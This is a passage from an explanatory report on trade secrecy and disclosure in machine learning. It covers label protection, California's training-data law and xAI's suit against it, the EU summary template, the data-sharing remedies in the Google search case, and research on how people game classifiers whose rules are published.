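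A vendor with a real secret must also prove that the defendant misused it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of acquiring secrets through former xAI employees. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI's revised complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

### Labels made with a published rule

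Once a company publishes a labelling rule, the rule is no longer secret. Neither the American statutes nor the EU directive addresses whether labels made with that rule are still protected, but their definitions suggest that this depends on how easily someone else could produce the same labels.

When a labelling rule is executable and its inputs are public, anyone can easily reproduce the labels. For example, anyone can run Meisenbacher and Norlander's no-poach rules over the franchise documents that California posts online and get every label. A vendor whose rule and inputs were both public would probably lose trade-secret protection for the labels, because others could readily ascertain them by proper means. California left this condition out of its definition of a trade secret, so a defendant there would have to raise it as a defence. If the vendor keeps the inputs secret, the labels remain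 hard to get because outsiders have nothing to run the rule on.

A written guideline leaves more to protect. Hansen and colleagues' readers all answered the same question but sometimes disagreed, so nobody could reproduce their labels exactly from the question alone. The question also doesn't reveal which passages the researchers chose. A company with a private file of labelled passages like this could probably claim both the labels and the selection as trade secrets.

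That claim would help only against someone who took the file. A competitor may use its own readers or a language model to apply the published guideline, and the law treats this as independent derivation. Labelling this way has also become cheap, because recent models apply codebooks about as well as doctoral students, according to Nakamura and colleagues. A defendant might argue that the vendor's labels are now readily ascertainable, though the vendor could answer that similar labels are not the same information.

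Companies may also lose protection through neglect. In an interview for *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets* (Robertson, 2026), Matthew Kohel, a partner at the law firm Saul Ewing, says that lawyers have concentrated on datasets and models and overlooked the labels and filtering tools that make data useful. For example, satellite images are easy to buy, but a company that labels them using its own records might be able to predict supply-chain problems.

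Kohel advises companies to claim ownership of labels, annotations and the labelling framework in their contracts with contractors and software providers. He also advises them to require confidentiality, limit access to the files and monitor who opens them. He blames much of the loss of trade secrets on careless employees, who might let an AI agent read more files than it needs. Robertson gives no figures or court cases, so "often unprotected" is one practitioner's impression.

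A company that publishes its labelling guide can no longer claim the guide as a trade secret. It might still withhold its decisions on disputed cases and the reasons for them. In He and colleagues' tutoring study, reasoned decisions of this kind helped models more than edits to the codebook did.

### California's training-data law

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to describe their training data, which is what companies most want to keep secret. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the developer of a public generative AI system to post documentation of its training data before each release or substantial modification (California Civil Code, section 3111). The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's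 model.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a developer must cover, including dataset sources or owners, the number of data points, any licences or personal information, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it collected them. The law requires a high-level summary but doesn't expressly require a list of individual works, so an illustrator can't use the summary to look up a particular drawing.

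xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its January motion claims trade secrets in the sources of the data, their size and the methods of cleaning them. The company's main constitutional argument is that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property, including trade secrets, without compensation. It also argues that the law forces it to speak and is too vague.

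In its motion, xAI uses legal data as an example. It argues that many developers would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use the legal site Justia or assemble a private collection of briefs. If xAI named such a source, it says, rivals would immediately try to get it too. It adds that disclosing the size of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would show which data it considers most useful.

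The argument about sources is the strongest of these. A rival can learn little from a dataset's total size about which texts its own data lacks, and the law allows ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing. xAI also points out that courts have issued orders protecting AI training data in other lawsuits, but those orders don't show that a short description of the data is a secret.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it hadn't alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations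 and hypotheticals". xAI could have been more specific without publishing anything, because courts accept evidence about trade secrets under seal.

xAI came closer on free speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and didn't believe that consumers would find them useless. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported a relaxed standard for laws of this kind.

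The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open.

Other developers have complied without revealing much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totalling "trillions of tokens". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave details about particular datasets. The day after it sued, xAI itself posted a limited summary that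 it said contained no trade secrets.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if California's attorney general accepts summaries as general as these, xAI will struggle to show that the law makes it lose any secrets. In xAI's favour, the law also covers models released before it existed, when a developer could more reasonably expect confidentiality. Sokhansanj contrasts AB 2013 with another California law, SB 53, which lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish. Such an exception weakens the objection about property, but it also lets the company decide first what the public sees.

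### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template requires more information about web content than California does. Developers that scraped websites must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they took. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used.

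The template asks for much less about private sources. A developer must say whether it has licensed data from rights holders, but it needn't name them. It reports the amount of text only as one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

This design answers part of xAI's objection. A rival can already crawl the same public websites, so the list of domains mostly helps publishers and authors who want to know whether a developer used their sites. The developer would not have to name a private archive of briefs, which would be harder for a rival to discover. A competitor might still learn something from seeing which sites the developer relied on most.

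The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to describe older ones. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines on August 2, 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) four days before the Commission gained that power, and followed it on September 2 with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI says the Astra summary also applies to all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so readers may not learn what data a particular update added.

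### Explaining a single decision

People may need to know why an automated decision went against them, which a summary of training data doesn't show. The EU Court of Justice considered such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, cited trade secrecy when she asked how it worked.

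The court held that EU data-protection law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A hypothetical example is "With two more years at your current address, you would have passed."

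If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access when a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with EU law. The ruling can't be appealed, and in late 2026 it still governs how national courts treat such requests. It covers automated decisions about people, so it does not create a general right to learn how a chatbot works.

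An explanation of what would have changed the result reveals less than publishing the rule or the model would, but many such explanations together could reveal a good deal about where the model's decision changes. A copier who collected thousands could in principle map that boundary, much as Tramèr and colleagues mapped decision trees by changing one feature at a time.

### Whether a description helps a rival

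According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its appeal that even an incomplete description of its data sources could show competitors which data to gather. Levine, a law professor at Elon University, is less worried about disclosure. In *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, he contrasts AI with the code of a voting machine or the formula of a fracking fluid. Publishing either reveals the secret, whereas trade-secret information about an AI system doesn't necessarily reveal how the system works inside. He argues that this information can still help people choose, test and interpret such systems.

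The experiments support Levine's view of models' inner workings. Image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same data often disagreed. Even the full dataset therefore didn't determine exactly what a model would do, and a summary of the data determines far less.

But xAI's fear doesn't depend on anyone learning how Grok works inside. A competitor that heard about a useful archive could license it and train a different model on it, and Levine's argument doesn't rule this out. A disclosure does more harm the harder the fact would be to discover otherwise. Rivals already assume that a chatbot's developer used public web pages, but they may never have thought of a particular archive.

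Kilic thinks the law already protects too much. She argues that companies can easily claim secrecy for source code, algorithms, datasets and training materials, which makes it hard for outsiders to challenge the claim or test a system for discrimination. She wants explicit public-interest exceptions, like those in other areas of intellectual property.

Buccafusco and colleagues explain why such exceptions are hard to apply case by case. Suppose a music service's secret algorithm favours songs that cost it less in royalties. A court can't tell whether secrecy is protecting a good invention or hiding this practice until someone examines the algorithm, and if the public examines it, the secret is gone. Charging companies a fee for secrecy wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since a company with something to hide would pay at least as readily as an honest one.

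The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* avoids part of this problem, because a judge or regulator can inspect the information in confidence. Buccafusco and colleagues accept that such limited disclosure is compatible with trade-secret protection, but warn that courts and agencies often lack the resources to analyse what they receive. They favour limits on secrecy specific to fields such as criminal sentencing or drug safety, where the public's need to know is clearer.

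## The Google search case: a court separates data from ranking technology

Courts seldom have to decide which parts of a machine-learning product a competitor may have, but Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., had to do so for Google Search. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine, under contracts that covered about half of all US queries. Those queries gave Google data on searches and clicks that its rivals lacked, and it used this data to improve its results. The plaintiffs asked Mehta to make Google share some of the data, and Google objected that rivals could use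 it to reverse engineer the search engine.

### How RankEmbed ranks pages

Google ranks pages by combining signals, which are numbers that measure something about a page or how well it fits a query. *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the case, mentions more than 100 raw signals. RankEmbed, a machine-learning model, produces one of the main signals.

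RankEmbed turns the query into a list of numbers and each page into another list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a higher total means a better match. Real lists are long, but in an invented example with only two numbers, the query "flat tyre help" becomes (0.9, 0.1).

| Page title | Numbers | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a punctured wheel | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
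| Flat to rent in Leeds | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The first page ranks highest even though its title shares no words with the query. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, likewise found that RankEmbed can identify the best documents even when a query lacks certain terms. The method is also very fast because a search engine can calculate the pages' numbers in advance.

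Google trained the model to assign these numbers, using part of the company's search logs and the scores that human raters had given to search results.

### Which parts are public, shared or secret

Google publishes the guidelines its raters follow, which run to well over a hundred pages. Raters use them to judge the quality of a page and how well a result meets the searcher's needs. The guidelines are the labelling rule, the raters' scores are the labels, and the queries and pages are the inputs.

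Users' clicks are harder to classify. A click is a sort of label, because it suggests that someone found a result promising, but the user wasn't following a labelling rule. According to the call notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether a change helps users. The raters' scores can correct for this, so a rival with only the clicks would lack an important part of RankEmbed's training data.

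Mehta's order of September 2, 2025 treated the parts as follows:

| Part | Role in the search engine | What rivals get |
|---|---|---|
| Rater guidelines | Labelling rule | Already public |
| Queries, results and users' reactions to them | Inputs and rough labels | The data behind Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice |
| Raters' scores | Labels | Nothing |
| RankEmbed itself and the ranking signals | Trained model and its outputs | Nothing |
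| List of the pages in Google's index, with a few facts about each | Guide to what is worth crawling | One snapshot |
| Contents of those pages | Inputs | Nothing, so rivals must crawl the web themselves |

Mehta calls Glue a "super query log". It links each query and its results to what the user did next, such as clicking on a link or hovering over it. The index snapshot has six items for each document: an identifier (with a note of duplicates), the web address, the date Google first saw that address, the date of the last crawl, a spam score and a flag for the type of device.

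Mehta also refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its Gemini models, its advertising data or its Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections between them. He excluded the Knowledge Graph because it does not come directly from user data, so Google's illegal contracts had not given it that advantage. The raters' scores stayed secret because the plaintiffs conceded that Google would not have to hand them over. Mehta did not base his refusals on whether the data would make Google easy to copy, so the order is a poor guide to which parts of a search engine are most useful to a copier.

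### The terms of the final judgment

The final judgment followed in December 2025. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explained who may have the data and what they may do with it. A "Qualified Competitor" must meet data-security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete. It must qualify again every year, because Google feared that a company might get the data and then drop its plans. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble qualifying.

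Recipients can't sell or share the datasets without permission, and must use the data to serve people through a search engine, search ads or an AI product that answers questions. The plaintiffs worried that Google's draft of this condition might forbid rivals to improve their own algorithms with the data. Mehta disagreed with that reading and confirmed that rivals may use the data this way.

Google must also syndicate its search results, supplying them to rivals for queries that the rivals' users type. This is meant as temporary help while a rival builds its own search engine. Mehta rejected the plaintiffs' broadest version partly because it would have let rivals effectively replicate how Google delivers its results pages. In December he agreed with Google that a recipient should not train language models on syndicated results.

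Mehta therefore took copying through a model's answers seriously, at least where a rival could choose the queries. But Glue also links queries to the results Google returned, and a recipient may use this data to improve its algorithms. If the shared records keep the order of those results, a rival could train on many of Google's past rankings, even though it can't train a language model on the rankings it receives live.

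### Why Mehta saw no threat to Google's "blueprints"

Mehta's main reason was that Google would hand over data and keep the technology. He stressed that the plaintiffs wanted only data used to train the RankEmbed models, not the models themselves or the signals they produced. The order does not cover algorithms, ranking signals, trained language models or even what he considered modest proprietary data, such as the terms Google has marked as important in a query or document.

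Mehta also compared the case with an earlier one against Microsoft, in which a judge had worried that forced disclosure would let competitors clone the company's products and would weaken its incentive to innovate. Mehta thought raw user data did not carry the same risk of cloning, and that this limited disclosure would not discourage Google from innovating.

The judge pointed out that Google had once given similar index data to a partner, Yahoo Japan. Rivals would still have to build crawlers, fetch the pages and process them. The Yahoo Japan agreement shows that Google could accept the risk of sharing such data on terms it had chosen. It is weaker evidence of what a determined competitor could learn from the data, since a partner has less reason to try.

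The distinction between data and technology is clear for RankEmbed's weights. The experiments with repeated training showed that even a team with all of a model's data would not get the same model. Google's rivals won't have all of RankEmbed's data. The distinction is less clear for some of the other items.

The spam score is Google's assessment of each page, so it looks much more like a label than raw data. A rival could fetch the pages and train a classifier to predict their scores, which would be ordinary distillation with the labels supplied in bulk. Mehta wrote that the narrowed index data would exclude what was largely a product of engineering and innovation, but Google's engineers presumably put considerable work into deciding what counts as spam.

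The two sides agreed that the list of web addresses also reflects Google's judgement, but disagreed over whether rivals should have it. In closing arguments, Google's lawyer warned that the list "will reveal what Google thinks is important and relevant". Mehta quoted the remark as a reason why a single disclosure would be enough to help rivals.

### What Nayak told Google's expert

The notes of the January 2025 call are more alarming. Nayak was talking to James Allan, a professor Google had hired as an expert witness, with Google's lawyers and consultants also on the line. One heading refers to how competitors could use disclosed information to "reverse engineer Google Search innovations". According to the notes, a rival could use distillation to approximate Google's ranking closely without having its ranking signals. Even hundreds of query-result combinations would let competitors approximate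 "certain Google signals", which they could use to train a model and "begin to recreate Google search".

A simplified calculation shows why a few hundred examples might reveal something. The call notes describe Google's top-level signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals. Suppose that a search engine orders pages by a score with only two raw signals, a page's quality q and its popularity p:

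score = a × log₂(q) + b × log₂(p)

The rival knows q and p for every page but not the weights a and b. It sees two pairs of results:

- A page with q = 4 and p = 1 ranks above a page with q = 1 and p = 8. Therefore 2a > 3b, so a is more than 1.5 times b.
- A page with q = 2 and p = 1 ranks below a page with q = 1 and p = 4. Therefore a < 2b, so a is less than twice b.

After two comparisons, the rival knows that quality counts for between 1.5 and 2 times as much as popularity. More comparisons could narrow the range. Even with a hundred signals instead of two, a rival could learn a lot from a few hundred well-chosen comparisons.

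But the calculation assumes the hardest part, which is that the rival already knows what Google's raw signals are and has its own measurements of them for every page. Nayak's claim is also quite narrow. Approximating some signals from hundreds of examples is plausible, since Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 250 labels and a supply of unlabelled images. But a search engine has to answer queries on every subject, and a few hundred examples cover almost none of them.

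Some signals, though, are little more than summaries of the logs. The notes describe Navboost as a table that counts how often users click on each document for each query, using the latest 13 months of data. A rival with suitable logs could build a similar table by counting, so it makes little difference to that rival that Google keeps the finished signal.

Nayak also described an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked on it. The signal favoured pages already at the top, because people click more on the first result. Suppose one page gets 30 clicks per 100 appearances in first place and another gets 20 in second place. If being first doubles a page's clicks, the top page would have got only 15 in second place, so the other page is better. Google's engineers developed a correction for this bias. A rival with the logs can see the clicks but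 must find its own way of correcting them, and might misjudge pages if it doesn't.

### A month or seventy days

The notes and Mehta's opinion differ on how much data RankEmbed needed. According to the notes, Google trained it on a sample from a single month. Mehta describes the log data as a percentage of 70 days of searches, but the percentage is blacked out in the public version of the opinion.

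The two accounts may refer to different versions of the model, since Mehta also mentions a later one called RankEmbedBERT. They may also describe similar amounts of data, since about 43% of 70 days' data would equal one full month, and a lower percentage would match a sample from a month. Neither document gives the number of queries, which would be more useful for estimating the cost of a copy.

RankEmbed used much less data than the 13 months' worth behind Navboost. A Google witness called the RankEmbed data a small fraction of the company's traffic, and Mehta found that the models trained on it had directly contributed to Google's lead in quality. A copier would want a small dataset that produces a valuable model. The notes also cite Google's FastSearch as proof of RankEmbed's quality. Google uses FastSearch to find pages on which its Gemini app and its cloud customers' AI systems can base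 their answers. A rival that rebuilt only this part could have a useful component for a chatbot.

The documents also differ on rare queries, known as the long tail. Mehta found that RankEmbed particularly helped Google with these queries, but according to the notes it can perform poorly on them. Both could be true if RankEmbed improved Google's answers to many rare queries and still failed on others. The difference matters because rivals say they most need help with the long tail.

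Nayak gave his warning about seven months before Mehta narrowed the plaintiffs' proposals. Those proposals would have let rivals send Google made-up queries. The notes link this to the month of training data, because if Google could train RankEmbed on so little, a rival might collect enough answers by sending queries. His warning was therefore partly about a wider remedy than the one Mehta ordered, and it doesn't show how much a rival could do with the data that remain in the remedy.

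### Google's request for a delay

Google appealed on January 16, 2026. The same day, it asked Mehta to suspend its duties to share index and user data and to syndicate results and ads, according to MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026). It did not ask to suspend the rest of the judgment. PYMNTS quotes Google's promise to do "everything short of turning over its data" or supplying syndicated results and ads during the appeal.

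Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, supported the request with an affidavit. She argued that a rival with the list of indexed pages could skip most of the web and crawl only the pages Google had chosen to keep. She also said that the user data would give rivals the output of Google's search technology, and warned that leaked spam scores would help spammers. In a later filing, described in MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google added that disclosure to competitors cannot be undone.

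Her point about crawling is hard to dispute. A list of worthwhile pages must save a newcomer some effort, and Mehta ordered Google to disclose it for that reason. But saving effort on crawling is different from learning how Google ranks the pages. Her point about the user data is closer to reverse engineering, because it concerns the link between queries and results.

The plaintiffs had already answered the general objection during the remedies hearings. In the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), they called Google's intellectual-property arguments exaggerated and maintained that Google could share index data, user data and search results without a risk of reverse engineering. They also argued that more data improves search, noting that Bing's results became more precise after Microsoft began supplying them to Yahoo, which brought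 Bing more queries. This is some evidence that data help, though Microsoft may have improved Bing in other ways at the same time.

The plaintiffs mostly argued that Google had asked for the delay too early. Mehta agreed on May 7 and refused the request, but left Google free to repeat it. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes his explanation that licence terms, safeguards and the identity of the recipients were "far from established". He therefore didn't have to decide whether Reid was right. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again.

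### Too much data or too little

Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, worry instead that Mehta may have narrowed the data so much that it will help rivals too little. The institute's website hosts the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government in the appeal.

The limits on the index data make this a reasonable concern. A single snapshot contains no pages that appear after Google takes it, so it will help little with searches for news or newly opened shops. The user data will be more recent, but two deliveries could still leave long gaps. Mehta wanted to give rivals a start and then have them rely on their own systems, and he declined to order periodic index updates over several years.

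Privacy filters could further reduce the value of the data. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, since few people search for a particular combination of names and places. They are also the queries for which a small search engine has the least data of its own. A filter that removed every rare query would protect users well but leave rivals with only common queries, such as searches for the weather.

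The European Union adopted rules in July 2026 that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google argued for the same kind of filter there and lost. Its method would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. The rules give rivals daily records for five years at prices based on cost, which is much more than the American judgment guarantees.

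### The appeal

In May 2026 Google asked the appeals court to throw out the whole case, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. If the judges decide that its contracts were legal, they could end the American data sharing without having to consider what rivals could reverse engineer from the data.

The government has also appealed, asking the appeals court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). DuckDuckGo, which would probably receive the shared data, filed a brief supporting the government in August.

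The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on October 21. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google and the government are still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond his order.

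### What the testimony can establish

The case has produced unusually detailed information about a secret product. Google's employees know how RankEmbed works and what data it uses, and they could face serious consequences for false answers under oath, so their testimony on these matters is good evidence, particularly where the other side has cross-examined them. The Nayak notes are weaker evidence because they record an unsworn conversation in which Google was preparing its own expert. They are still useful for technical details that don't obviously help Google's argument, such as RankEmbed's trouble with some rare queries.

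No rival had received this data, so witnesses could only predict what a rival would do with it, and testifying under oath doesn't make predictions more accurate. Reid and Nayak's employer stood to lose if the sharing went ahead, while the rivals who testified that the data would improve their search engines stood to gain.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. The plaintiffs wanted rivals to give better answers (task accuracy), whereas Google feared that they would reproduce its rankings (fidelity). An anecdote in the call notes shows how far these goals can differ. Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was once reportedly a Holocaust denier's page, and its engineers changed the system so that reliable pages came first. A faithful copy of the older rankings would have included the denier's page, which a rival seeking only good results would have wanted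 to leave out.

A test of the shared data would need to measure both. Testers could record a rival's results before and after it received the data, using queries that do not appear in the shared logs. Raters could score the quality of the results without knowing which search engine produced them. The testers would also count how many of the rival's top ten pages matched Google's, and look separately at queries for which the raters thought Google had done badly.

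If the rival's results improved and it did not pick up Google's mistakes, the data would have helped it compete without copying much of Google's ranking. If the rival began to make the same odd choices as Google on new queries, Reid's warning would look much stronger. More overlap on ordinary queries would prove little, because two good search engines should list a well-known company's official site first.

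The public rater guidelines would allow a further comparison between a version of the rival's model trained on the logs alone and one trained on the logs plus scores that a language model produced by applying the guidelines. The difference between them would show how much the published rule adds once a company has the inputs. Google could train a third version with its real scores to measure how much it protects by keeping those scores secret. Google already has the data to run these tests, but its rivals would have good reason to distrust an experiment that Google designed and ran alone.

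## Whether disclosed rules help people evade a system

Google's warning about leaked spam scores concerned spammers, who only want their pages to get past the filter. A disclosed rule may be enough for that even if it is useless for copying the filter. But hiding a rule also leaves honest people guessing, and their wrong guesses can harm the system's owner more than disclosure would.

### A loan with a published cutoff

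*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change their inputs to get a better label. In one hypothetical example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy books they won't read to improve their child's chance of admission.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two moves. The owner publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their input only if the benefit of a better label is larger than the cost of the change. An owner who knows the costs can predict these responses and choose a classifier that accounts for them.

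Suppose a bank gives every applicant a whole-number credit score, and only people who score 60 or more will repay. Applicants can raise their scores for $20 a point without becoming more likely to repay, and a loan is worth $200 to them. They will therefore pay for at most nine points ($180), because ten would cost the full $200.

If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone who started at 51 or above gets a loan, including many who won't repay. If it publishes a cutoff of 69 instead, an applicant at 60 can still reach it for $180, while an applicant at 59 would gain nothing by trying. The bank then lends to exactly the right people even though everyone knows the rule, but good borrowers who start between 60 and 68 must each spend up to $180 to qualify.

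Hardt and colleagues prove that an owner can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier if each possible input has its own price, as any given number of books does. For costs in general, no known method solves the problem efficiently. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the cost estimates were partly wrong.

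### When hiding the rule backfires

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the owner prepares for well-informed applicants but then keeps the classifier secret. Applicants have to estimate it from what happened to people they know. In the loan example, the results depend on their guess:

| Bank's policy | Who gets a loan, by original score | Mistakes |
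|---|---|---|
| Publishes a cutoff of 60 | 51 and above | Lends to 51–59 |
| Publishes a cutoff of 69 | 60 and above | None |
| Hides a cutoff of 69, applicants guess 66 | 69 and above | Refuses 60–68 |
| Hides a cutoff of 69, applicants guess 72 | 63 and above | Refuses 60–62 |

If borrowers guess that the cutoff is 66 when it is really 69, they are wrong about only three scores, 66 to 68, but the bank ends up refusing good borrowers at nine. Those who start between 60 and 65 raise their scores to 66 and fall short, while those between 66 and 68 do nothing because they think they are safe. People who change their inputs stop as soon as they think they have done enough, so a small error in the guess can affect all of them.

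Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their guess of the classifier, minus the error rate when they respond to the real one. Let E be the share of people whose final label differs between the two cases, and e the error rate under disclosure. With two possible labels, each person whose label differs is classified correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. Secrecy can correct errors for at most a share e of people, so it must create new errors for at least E − e. The price is therefore at least E − 2e, and secrecy must raise the error rate when E is more than twice e.

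The researchers then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Each applicant estimated the classifier from a sample of its decisions. With small samples, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the hidden classifier refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have accepted if it had been disclosed. With 4,096 decisions per applicant, the reduction in accuracy was still about four points. Secrecy is likely to hurt applicants with few contacts most, because they have fewer decisions to learn from.

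If the bank could hide its cutoff so well that nobody reacted to it, it could set the cutoff at 60 and classify everyone correctly. Ghalme and colleagues doubt that real lenders can rely on such secrecy. In Germany, for example, a project collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. Ghalme and colleagues did find that secrecy helped in some cases, when applicants' wrong guesses happened to correct the classifier's mistakes. A classifier's owner who could predict those guesses could also allow for them.

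Hiding a rule can also make it harder for the owner to learn which rule works. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider an owner who keeps updating a classifier while people see only earlier versions, as when universities publish past admission cutoffs. People respond to a weighted average of those versions, in which each counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some cases, hiding the current version multiplies the owner's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9. An owner who already had the right classifier could keep using it and make no mistakes.

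### Disclosing part of a rule

A company could also publish a vague version of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the company announce several possible classifiers, one of which is real. They assume people are cautious and change their inputs only if the change would satisfy every classifier on the list.

Suppose the bank's real cutoff is 60, but it announces only that the cutoff lies between 60 and 75. Cautious applicants aim for 75, which is too expensive for anyone who starts below 66, so those applicants don't try to raise their scores. Applicants between 66 and 74 pay for points they didn't need. The bank then correctly refuses everyone below 60 and lends to everyone else. But an applicant at 55 who is willing to gamble could spend $100 to reach 60, so the method depends heavily on people being cautious.

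Being vague about more than the cutoff can improve accuracy further. In a simulation Hikri and Rosenfeld designed to show this could happen, their classifier was 88.4% accurate under full disclosure, 94.5% when the owner announced two possible classifiers and 99.2% with three. On employment records from Alabama, also with simulated reactions, accuracy rose as they allowed more vagueness and then levelled off. When they trained a classifier for full disclosure and added the vagueness afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss. As in the Prosper simulation, the owner did badly by planning for informed people and then withholding the information.

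### What people did in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested disclosure on volunteers in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how the volunteers used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do. In some weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use led it to classify them as, for example, a high earner. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting, while others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

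Disclosing the formula made standard prediction rules perform 23% worse. Rules the researchers had designed to account for manipulation performed only 9.3% worse, with a margin of error of about eight points either way.

To design these rules, they first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured how much each responded. Sending more texts turned out to be the easiest change, so a rule that relies on texts is a poor one to publish. In the study's 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues give the errors their model predicts for final versions of the rules:

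| Rule for guessing | Typical error if hidden | Typical error if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Income, anticipating manipulation | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Intelligence, standard | $4.97 | $4.99 |
| Intelligence, anticipating manipulation | $4.97 | $4.98 |

For income, designing the rule to anticipate manipulation costs the owner about a cent if the rule stays secret and saves 29 cents if it is disclosed. For intelligence, disclosure makes little difference, whether or not the rule is designed this way.

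Everyone in the experiment knew what the label meant, and the 23% loss came from also revealing the formula. Publishing a written guideline while hiding the trained model is closer to revealing only the label, whereas publishing an executable rule is much more like revealing the formula.

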